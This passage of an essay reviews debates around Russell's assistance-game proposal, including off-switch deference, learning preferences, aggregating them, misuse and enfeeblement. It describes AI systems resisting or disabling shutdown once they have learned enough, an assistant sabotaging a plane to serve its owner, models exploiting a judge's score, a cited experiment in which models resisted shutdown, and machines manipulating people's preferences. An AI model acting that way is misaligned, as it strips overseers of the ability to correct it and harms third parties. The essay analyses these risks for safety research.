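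Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, raised a different objection in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. A machine that defers because it has something to learn could avoid shutdown, learn all it can by observing people, and then act on its own conclusions. Suppose a person errs 10 percent of the time, so that waiting for her is worth 30. Disabling the switch would be worth 32.5 if the machine could then learn by observation, with 95 percent accuracy, whether she would benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that other sources of information could create this incentive to disable the switch. Once the machine has nothing left to learn, it averages over its remaining uncertainty and behaves as if it had a fixed objective. Arbital adds that a machine able to foresee this may resist shutdown from the start.

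The AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who had spent two summers at Russell's center, wrote in *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”* (2019) that Russell had partly dealt with priors that leave out the truth, but not with a machine that learns all it can and then stops accepting correction. He conceded that stopping might be fine if the machine had learned people's true preferences.

Shah made that his reply to both Carey and Yudkowsky. A machine with correct beliefs would know by then that people don't want to be killed and do want to be happy, so it would do good without supervision. The danger arises only if its beliefs are wrong, and he thought it a strong claim that nobody could write down even a reasonable prior. The reply is correct, but people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the machine is wrong without knowing it, and in those cases the same error may make it unwilling to be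 switched off. That leaves only a period of deference while the machine is still learning, which gives designers a chance to find their mistakes.

Turner worried more broadly that Russell's approach needs one component after another to be "right enough". For example, the machine has to identify, within its own model of the world, the person whose preferences it should learn. Turner preferred a machine that predicts how highly a person would rate each action after long thought and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. He expected errors in these predictions to make the machine less useful without turning it against people.

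### When people send the wrong signal

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions whether a machine would value learning. The off-switch theorem resembles the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Good's proof applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading. Designers could choose not to build such machines, but Neth replies that many people are cautious in this way and may want machines that share their caution. Certainty about updating is harder to secure, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and even a well-built machine could malfunction.

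Neth's other objection applies even when a machine does value learning. In the book, Russell describes an assistant considering an expensive hotel, whose value to the traveler could be anything from −40 to 60 with equal probability. Booking it right away is worth 10 on average, and asking her first is worth 18. Neth changes the range to −10 to 90, so the assistant is 90 percent sure she would like the hotel. Booking right away is now worth 40, and asking first is worth 40.5. But her answer might be misleading, because she misheard the question or is deceiving herself about what she wants. If that happens more than about 1.2 percent of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking.

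A machine can take a person's answer into account without deferring to it. Suppose the person in the ±50 example errs 40 percent of the time. After she says no, the action still has a 61 percent chance of being good, so a machine free to overrule her would go ahead whatever she answered.

One reply is that a machine should sometimes overrule people who are mistaken, as with the toddler, and Neth accepts this where the machine has a reasonable prior. But Russell proposed uncertainty because nobody can write down the right objective, and writing down the right prior may be just as hard. Neth concludes that proofs of safety must rest either on strong assumptions, which may not hold for real machines, or on weak ones, which don't prove much. This is a serious problem for Russell's hope of "provably beneficial" AI. It is less damaging to the more modest claim that uncertainty makes a machine easier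 to correct than a fixed objective does, since a machine certain of its objective would not defer even to someone who errs very rarely.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) support that modest claim in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They proved that when people have limited rationality, a machine stays under their supervision only if it models its uncertainty about what they want. Such uncertainty is not sufficient, however. For shutdown, they propose giving the instruction strict priority, so that no gain on a task, however large, could justify evading it. Current language models don't reliably respect such priorities. They cite an experiment in which most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it came from the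 user.

All these calculations treat the person's error rate as known. In practice, a machine has to infer it from the same behavior it uses to infer preferences. If a chess player gives away her queen, she may have blundered, or she may be letting a child win. The machine can separate these explanations only by making assumptions about how people think. Russell admits in the book that people are "not even close to being rational". Shah thought it extremely hard to get a model connecting behavior with preferences completely right. He thought people might be able to correct the model's errors as they appeared if uncertainty kept the machine open to shutdown, but he wasn't sure this would be enough.

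### From small games to working assistants

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell again co-authored, tackled a building task in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player sees the plan of a house and starts building. The assistant can't see the plan and has to infer it from the player's actions. Both gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one.

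A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Most of the assistant's early guesses lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict the plan and the player's next moves, then chooses what to build with a search procedure adapted from the Go and chess program AlphaZero. With this assistant, a simulated player placed or broke about 158 blocks instead of 200, and the pair completed 80 percent of the house instead of 71 percent.

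The researchers also had real people build the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. Players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks. The study didn't include an assistant trained with full RLHF, which the researchers judged hard to apply to the game.

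The experiment also tested models of human error. Simulated players that chose nearly perfect moves predicted real people's behavior poorly. Those that imitated recorded games predicted it better, but built more slowly than people do. The best assistants were trained with a combination of imitation and planning. The researchers could tell a mistake from a preference because they had given the players the plans, but nobody has such a plan for what people want from life.

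AssistanceZero tests helpfulness, not whether an assistant accepts shutdown. The assistant had no off switch to protect, and undoing a wall is a much easier correction to accept than being stopped. Laidlaw and colleagues did warn of a related danger in one variant of the standard algorithm, where rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks could give it a reason to keep the player from building. They hope to train language models in a similar way, by treating a conversation as a game in which the model has to discover the user's task and a second language model judges whether the task was completed. This would reward clarifying questions, but the judge's score would be another target that a model could learn to exploit.

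Two papers from July 2026 address how much computation assistance games require. One of them, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), presents the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for repeated games between a person and an assistant. Russell and his skeptical colleague Michael I. Jordan are among its co-authors. Over many rounds, the pair is guaranteed to earn at least about 63 percent of what the best joint strategy would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more in every game, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. The guarantee assumes that the person also follows a prescribed algorithm and that the assistant sees the payoff after each round, whereas in the original assistance game the machine never sees it.

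*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) bears more directly on correction. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident that she wants the second. With ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, she can't stop the robot from completing the wrong shape. If she places her block at the side, her move fits both shapes, so the robot keeps its belief and puts its block on top. If she places hers on top, the robot puts its block at the side.

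A robot reasons differently if it expects her to choose moves that reveal her goal. If she wanted a block on top, she would have put it there herself, because that move is unambiguous. A block at the side must therefore mean the other shape. One move now overrides even a strongly mistaken prior, and the calculation takes little computation. The proof covers only games in which each goal has its own distinguishing move and the person loses nothing by making that move, and it assumes that she is almost perfectly rational. The prior must also give her real goal some probability, so the method doesn't remove Carey's objection.

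## What could still go wrong if machines did serve human preferences?

Most of the results about assistance games concern one person and one machine. In the chapter "Complications: Us", Russell asks what changes when a machine's actions affect many people, who want different things and sometimes want each other to do badly. He said on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that he had not begun to solve two further problems, misuse and the loss of human skills.

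### Loyal machines and impartial ones

A machine could serve only its owner. In another of Russell's stories about Harriet and Robbie, her anniversary dinner clashes with a meeting with a secretary-general, so Robbie has arranged a computer malfunction to delay the secretary-general's plane. A robot that serves Harriet's preferences won't do such things if she cares about other people, but if she doesn't, it might also steal for her. Making her liable for its actions would only give it a reason to avoid detection. Even a law-abiding Robbie would cut in line at the supermarket, and would walk past a stranger having a heart attack to keep Harriet's ice cream from melting.

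In his Overcoming Bias post *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that Russell seems to imagine a world where only Harriet has an advanced robot. Hanson argued that if nearly everyone has one, the other robots will watch for violations and work together to discourage them. Rohin Shah also thought social penalties might scale up this way, depending on whether AI makes it easier to break norms or to catch people who break them. Neither argument is much reassurance for people who can't afford a robot as capable as Harriet's.

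The alternative is a machine that gives everyone's preferences equal weight. In what Russell calls the Somalia problem, Harriet comes home hungry, and her robot, Robbie, tells her it is leaving because people in Somalia need its help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one, and people in Somalia would get no help either. Russell suggests that Robbie should have some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid, or that society could compensate her for the time Robbie spends helping others.

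Hanson replied that any extra weight for Harriet could again lead Robbie to steal for her. Suppose an evening of Robbie's work does 100 times as much good in Somalia as in Harriet's kitchen. Robbie stays home only if it counts her interests more than 100 times as heavily as a stranger's. But then it would also take 100 units of well-being from a stranger to give her one. A single weight can't make the robot both useful to its owner and harmless to everyone else. People mostly avoid this dilemma by treating harm as worse than a failure to help. Russell accepts such moral rules only because following them tends to have good consequences, and it is unclear whether a machine that could calculate the consequences itself would follow them.

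### Adding up preferences, including nasty ones

Russell supports impartiality with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose a machine acts for a group and is indifferent between two outcomes whenever every member is. Given the usual rules of consistency, it must then maximize a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal.

The theorem assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs. If they don't, the weights have to shift toward the people whose beliefs turn out to be more accurate. Suppose Alice wants to go to the movies and thinks there is a 90 percent chance of rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and thinks the chance is 10 percent. Both are happy with a plan to see a movie if it rains and go to the beach if it doesn't, since each expects to get their way. If they began with equal weights and it rains, Alice's preferences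 then count nine times as much as Bob's.

Adding people's utilities also requires a common scale, which their choices don't reveal. Alice would make the same choices whether a lollipop and a pinprick were worth +1 and −1 to her or +1,000 and −1,000. Russell suspects that people's scales don't differ by very large factors and that machines could learn them. He has no answer for decisions that affect how many people will exist, where adding up happiness can favor a vast population whose lives are barely worth living.

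Preferences about other people cause further trouble. Let *a* and *b* stand for Alice's and Bob's own well-being. In Russell's model, Alice's utility is *a* + *cb* and Bob's is *b* + *da*, where *c* and *d* measure how much they care about each other. The total is (1 + *d*)*a* + (1 + *c*)*b*, so the machine favors whoever the other person cares about more. If Alice is selfish (*c* = 0), Bob is kind (*d* = 0.5), and well-being rises with the logarithm of resources, the machine divides 100 units by giving Alice 60 and Bob 40. Russell writes that Bob would be at peace with this outcome and would even resist a transfer back to himself. This doesn't follow if the machine maximizes the total. At the best split, a small transfer from Alice to Bob leaves the total almost unchanged, so Bob would gain about as much utility as Alice lost, which means the model does penalize him for his kindness.

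Suppose Alice's utility is *a* + *cb*, where *a* is her own well-being and *b* is Bob's. If *c* is negative, she enjoys Bob's suffering. Harsanyi thought that a calculation of the common good should ignore such preferences, and Russell cautiously agrees, although this departs from his rule that designers shouldn't decide what people ought to want. Envy is harder to remove. If Alice also loses *e* for every unit by which Bob is better off than she is, her utility becomes (1 + *e*)*a* + (*c* − *e*)*b*. An Alice who cares a lot about Bob but is envious (*c* = 0.65, *e* = 0.5) then makes the same choices as one who cares a little and feels no envy (*c* = 0.1, *e* = 0). A machine designed to ignore envy would have to treat the two very differently, but it couldn't tell them apart by their choices. Russell also worries that envy and pride may be tied to self-respect, so that ignoring them could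 do harm.

### Preferences that change

Even one person's preferences can conflict. Russell describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. Another trial added 30 seconds at 15°C. Most people chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it involved more discomfort. Kahneman's explanation is that people remember the worst moment and the end of an experience, and mostly neglect how long it lasted. A machine would have to decide whether to minimize the discomfort people feel at the time or follow the preference they form from memory.

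Preferences also change over time. People who become seriously ill often change their minds about which treatments they want. Russell distinguishes this from discovering a preference, as someone might by trying durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting.

A machine might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, as Russell believes social-media algorithms do. Designers could remove the incentive by judging the machine only by the preferences people had at the start. But a machine built this way in ancient Rome would still be putting on gladiator fights today. Designers also cannot forbid all influence, because any useful robot changes its owner's experiences and therefore what she wants. Russell suggests that machines learn people's *meta-preferences*, their views on which ways of changing preferences are acceptable. For example, many people would accept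 changes that came from travel, debate or quiet reflection.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats influence on preferences as the central problem. Kanwal and Tran argue that people partly form their preferences while using technology, and even while answering questions about what they want. For example, people favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to influence people without manipulation and only in ways those people would endorse on reflection. But successful manipulation may also leave people endorsing the result. Russell's appeal to meta-preferences has the same weakness, since a machine could change those too.

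### Are preferences the wrong target?

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no fixed representation of human values will keep a powerful machine safe. Data about what people choose can't establish what they ought to choose. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality can't be measured on a common scale. If he was right, no single utility function can represent them all. Machines also change the world that gave people's values their original meaning. For instance, an assistant trained to obtain consent might build so much trust that users agree to things they would otherwise have refused.

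Spizzirri applies this criticism to assistance games too, because assuming that people have a utility function is already a moral commitment. But Spizzirri says the failure happens when a system stops revising its account of what people value, and Russell's machine is supposed to keep learning, which answers part of the criticism. The machine still looks for a single ranking of outcomes for each person, and if Berlin is right, that ranking may not exist.

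Russell answered a related objection in Noema Magazine, whose editor had written that people will never agree on one conception of the good life. According to Nathan Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell replied that nobody he knows in the field wants to install a universal set of values. Machines could learn a separate model of each person's preferences, he said, so an action that affected only Chinese people or only Americans would reflect what that group wants. When an action affects both groups, somebody has to make tradeoffs, whether that is an AI system, the United Nations or God.

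This is a good answer to the question "Whose values?", but it doesn't answer Berlin. People do have to make tradeoffs, but that doesn't mean their preferences determine the right ones. Russell also said that when a religious belief requires killing someone, that person's right to life outweighs it "every time". Adding up preferences can't guarantee that, because enough believers could outweigh one victim, so Russell is relying on a separate moral rule.

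### Misuse

The chapter "Misuses of AI" covers people who don't want their machines to be beneficial, as well as harms that nobody intends. Its subjects include surveillance, automated blackmail, deepfakes (realistic fake recordings), biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and job losses. Russell proposes a right to "mental security", or life in a largely true information environment, and opposes machines that can decide to kill people. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson questioned both positions. He thought that lies have too many borderline cases for law to handle well, and that a machine might kill the wrong people less often than soldiers do. The second objection depends on whoever launches the weapon wanting to spare the innocent. Weapons that need no operators would let a small group attack as many people as its budget allowed, and greater accuracy would make such attacks worse.

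Even if safe machines exist, people could still misuse AI by building unsafe ones. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Russell compared the problem to malware but called it much worse, since people could put the same general capabilities into a system without a "safety catch". In the book, he worries less that a villain's plan would succeed than that the villain would lose control of a badly designed machine with access to weapons. Nick Bostrom and others have proposed using beneficial superintelligent AI to destroy malicious systems, but Russell isn't reassured by the prospect of people huddling in bunkers during the battle. He would start with an international campaign against cybercrime, which could serve as a model for policing dangerous AI.

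In his 2020 review for Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander argued that several of the chapter's harms were overstated. He wrote that deepfakes had been around for a couple of years and had led to nothing worse than teenagers making pornography. People could already forge photographs and documents, and he saw no reason why forged video should be so much more dangerous. He hadn't seen anyone prove that algorithms are generally more biased than people, and the evidence suggested that automation wasn't destroying jobs. He feared that if people who warn about AI fell for every panic, nobody would believe them when it mattered.

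His comparison applies best to a single fake, which people can learn to distrust as they did with photographs, and less well to persuasion in general. Unlike a forged video, a chatbot can hold a separate conversation with each person and respond to their doubts. Kanwal and Tran note that users can become emotionally dependent on AI therapists and romantic partners, which could give whoever controls such a system considerable influence over them.

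On jobs, the two men were partly talking about different periods. Alexander's evidence was about what automation had done by 2020, but the book says machines might do essentially all routine physical and mental work more cheaply than people within a few decades. The survival of jobs so far can't refute that forecast, although Hanson also doubted it. Russell has kept to his view, warning in February 2026 that AI could replace millions of jobs, particularly in customer service and technical support (Gairola, 2026, *Stuart Russell Says AI Could Turn Humans 'Into Less Than A Human Being'*).

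### Open weights, chip locks and certification

Misuse has become a larger part of Russell's public warnings. In November 2026 he warned on the Estonian broadcaster ERR about open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Within a year, he said, they could pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people, because users could remove the safeguards and create biological weapons (Daily Baltic, *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands*, 2026). Since nobody can recall software once it is released, he suggested that manufacturers build a security lock into chips that users can't remove. He also called for a universal way to shut down AI agents, using a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself.

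Others also doubt that developers can keep control by themselves. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, points out that the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models shows the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. A chip lock would work wherever the chip went and whoever had trained the model. But it would do nothing about chips already in use, and it would need a reliable way to tell dangerous computations from harmless ones.

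Russell also wants governments to certify models before release. In the February remarks that Gairola reported, he said that letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" was a dereliction of duty. This is a change from the book. There he wrote that a law requiring AI to be "safe and controllable" would carry no weight, because the words had no precise meaning and no known engineering method could ensure either. He hoped that researchers would first develop provably beneficial designs, which regulators could then turn into templates for software companies to follow.

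No such proofs exist for today's language models, so certification would have to rely on tests, which can miss dangerous behavior. Developers would still have to provide evidence of safety before release. Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that big American labs are warning of risks just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. The warnings may still be true, but the labs' commercial interest in such rules is a good reason not to let them write the tests.

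### Enfeeblement

Even if machines serve people well and nobody misuses them, people might hand over so much that they no longer know how their own civilization works. Russell takes the idea from E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people depend on a machine they understand less and less, and can't repair it when it begins to fail. He estimates that the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching. They had to, because civilization could continue only if the next generation learned how to run it. Once machines can run it, people have much less practical reason to learn. Russell's example is medicine, which takes many years of school, college and hospital work to learn.

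A machine that understood human preferences would recognize the danger of people relying on it too much, because people value autonomy and competence. It might refuse to tie someone's shoelaces, as parents do when they want a child to learn. But people are shortsighted and may overrule it. Russell's design makes this more likely, since a machine that accepts correction also accepts instructions to do more. The machine could treat such an instruction as a mistake, but a machine that often did so would be much harder to control.

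Russell describes a tragedy of the commons, in which choices that make sense for each person leave everyone worse off. Suppose that learning a skill takes a person 10 units of effort and brings her 4 units of benefit, while the rest of society gains 20. She is better off by 6 if she doesn't learn it. If everyone learns, each person comes out 14 ahead, and if nobody does, nobody gains anything. A machine that served only her preferences would help her avoid the work. An impartial machine would urge her to study, but she would have little reason to buy it.

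For this reason, Russell thinks the solution is cultural rather than technical. People would have to come to value ability and independence more than comfort, a change he compares to a modern version of Sparta's military ethos. He admits that this would mean engineering human preferences on a global scale, possibly with the help of superintelligent machines, though one chapter earlier he urged "extreme caution" about doing this. He doesn't say how a society could do it while leaving people free to decide what they want. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said he didn't yet understand how the necessary cultural process would work.

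By 2026 Russell was describing enfeeblement as a present danger. Gairola quotes him as saying that taking over all of someone's cognitive functions turns them "into less than a human being". According to Daily Baltic, he told ERR that children who give AI their most demanding thinking can quickly lose the ability to do it themselves. He thought a good AI tutor should motivate students and adapt to how they learn instead of just giving them answers.

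Shortsightedness is a problem here too, since a child who wants to finish her homework may prefer an AI that gives her the answers. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Russell said that if machines didn't give autonomy the right weight, people might lose it too gradually to notice, like a frog in slowly heated water. His interviewer, Lucas Perry, suggested that people may value autonomy mainly because it helps them get other things they want. If so, a machine that provided those things more reliably would have much less reason to protect autonomy.
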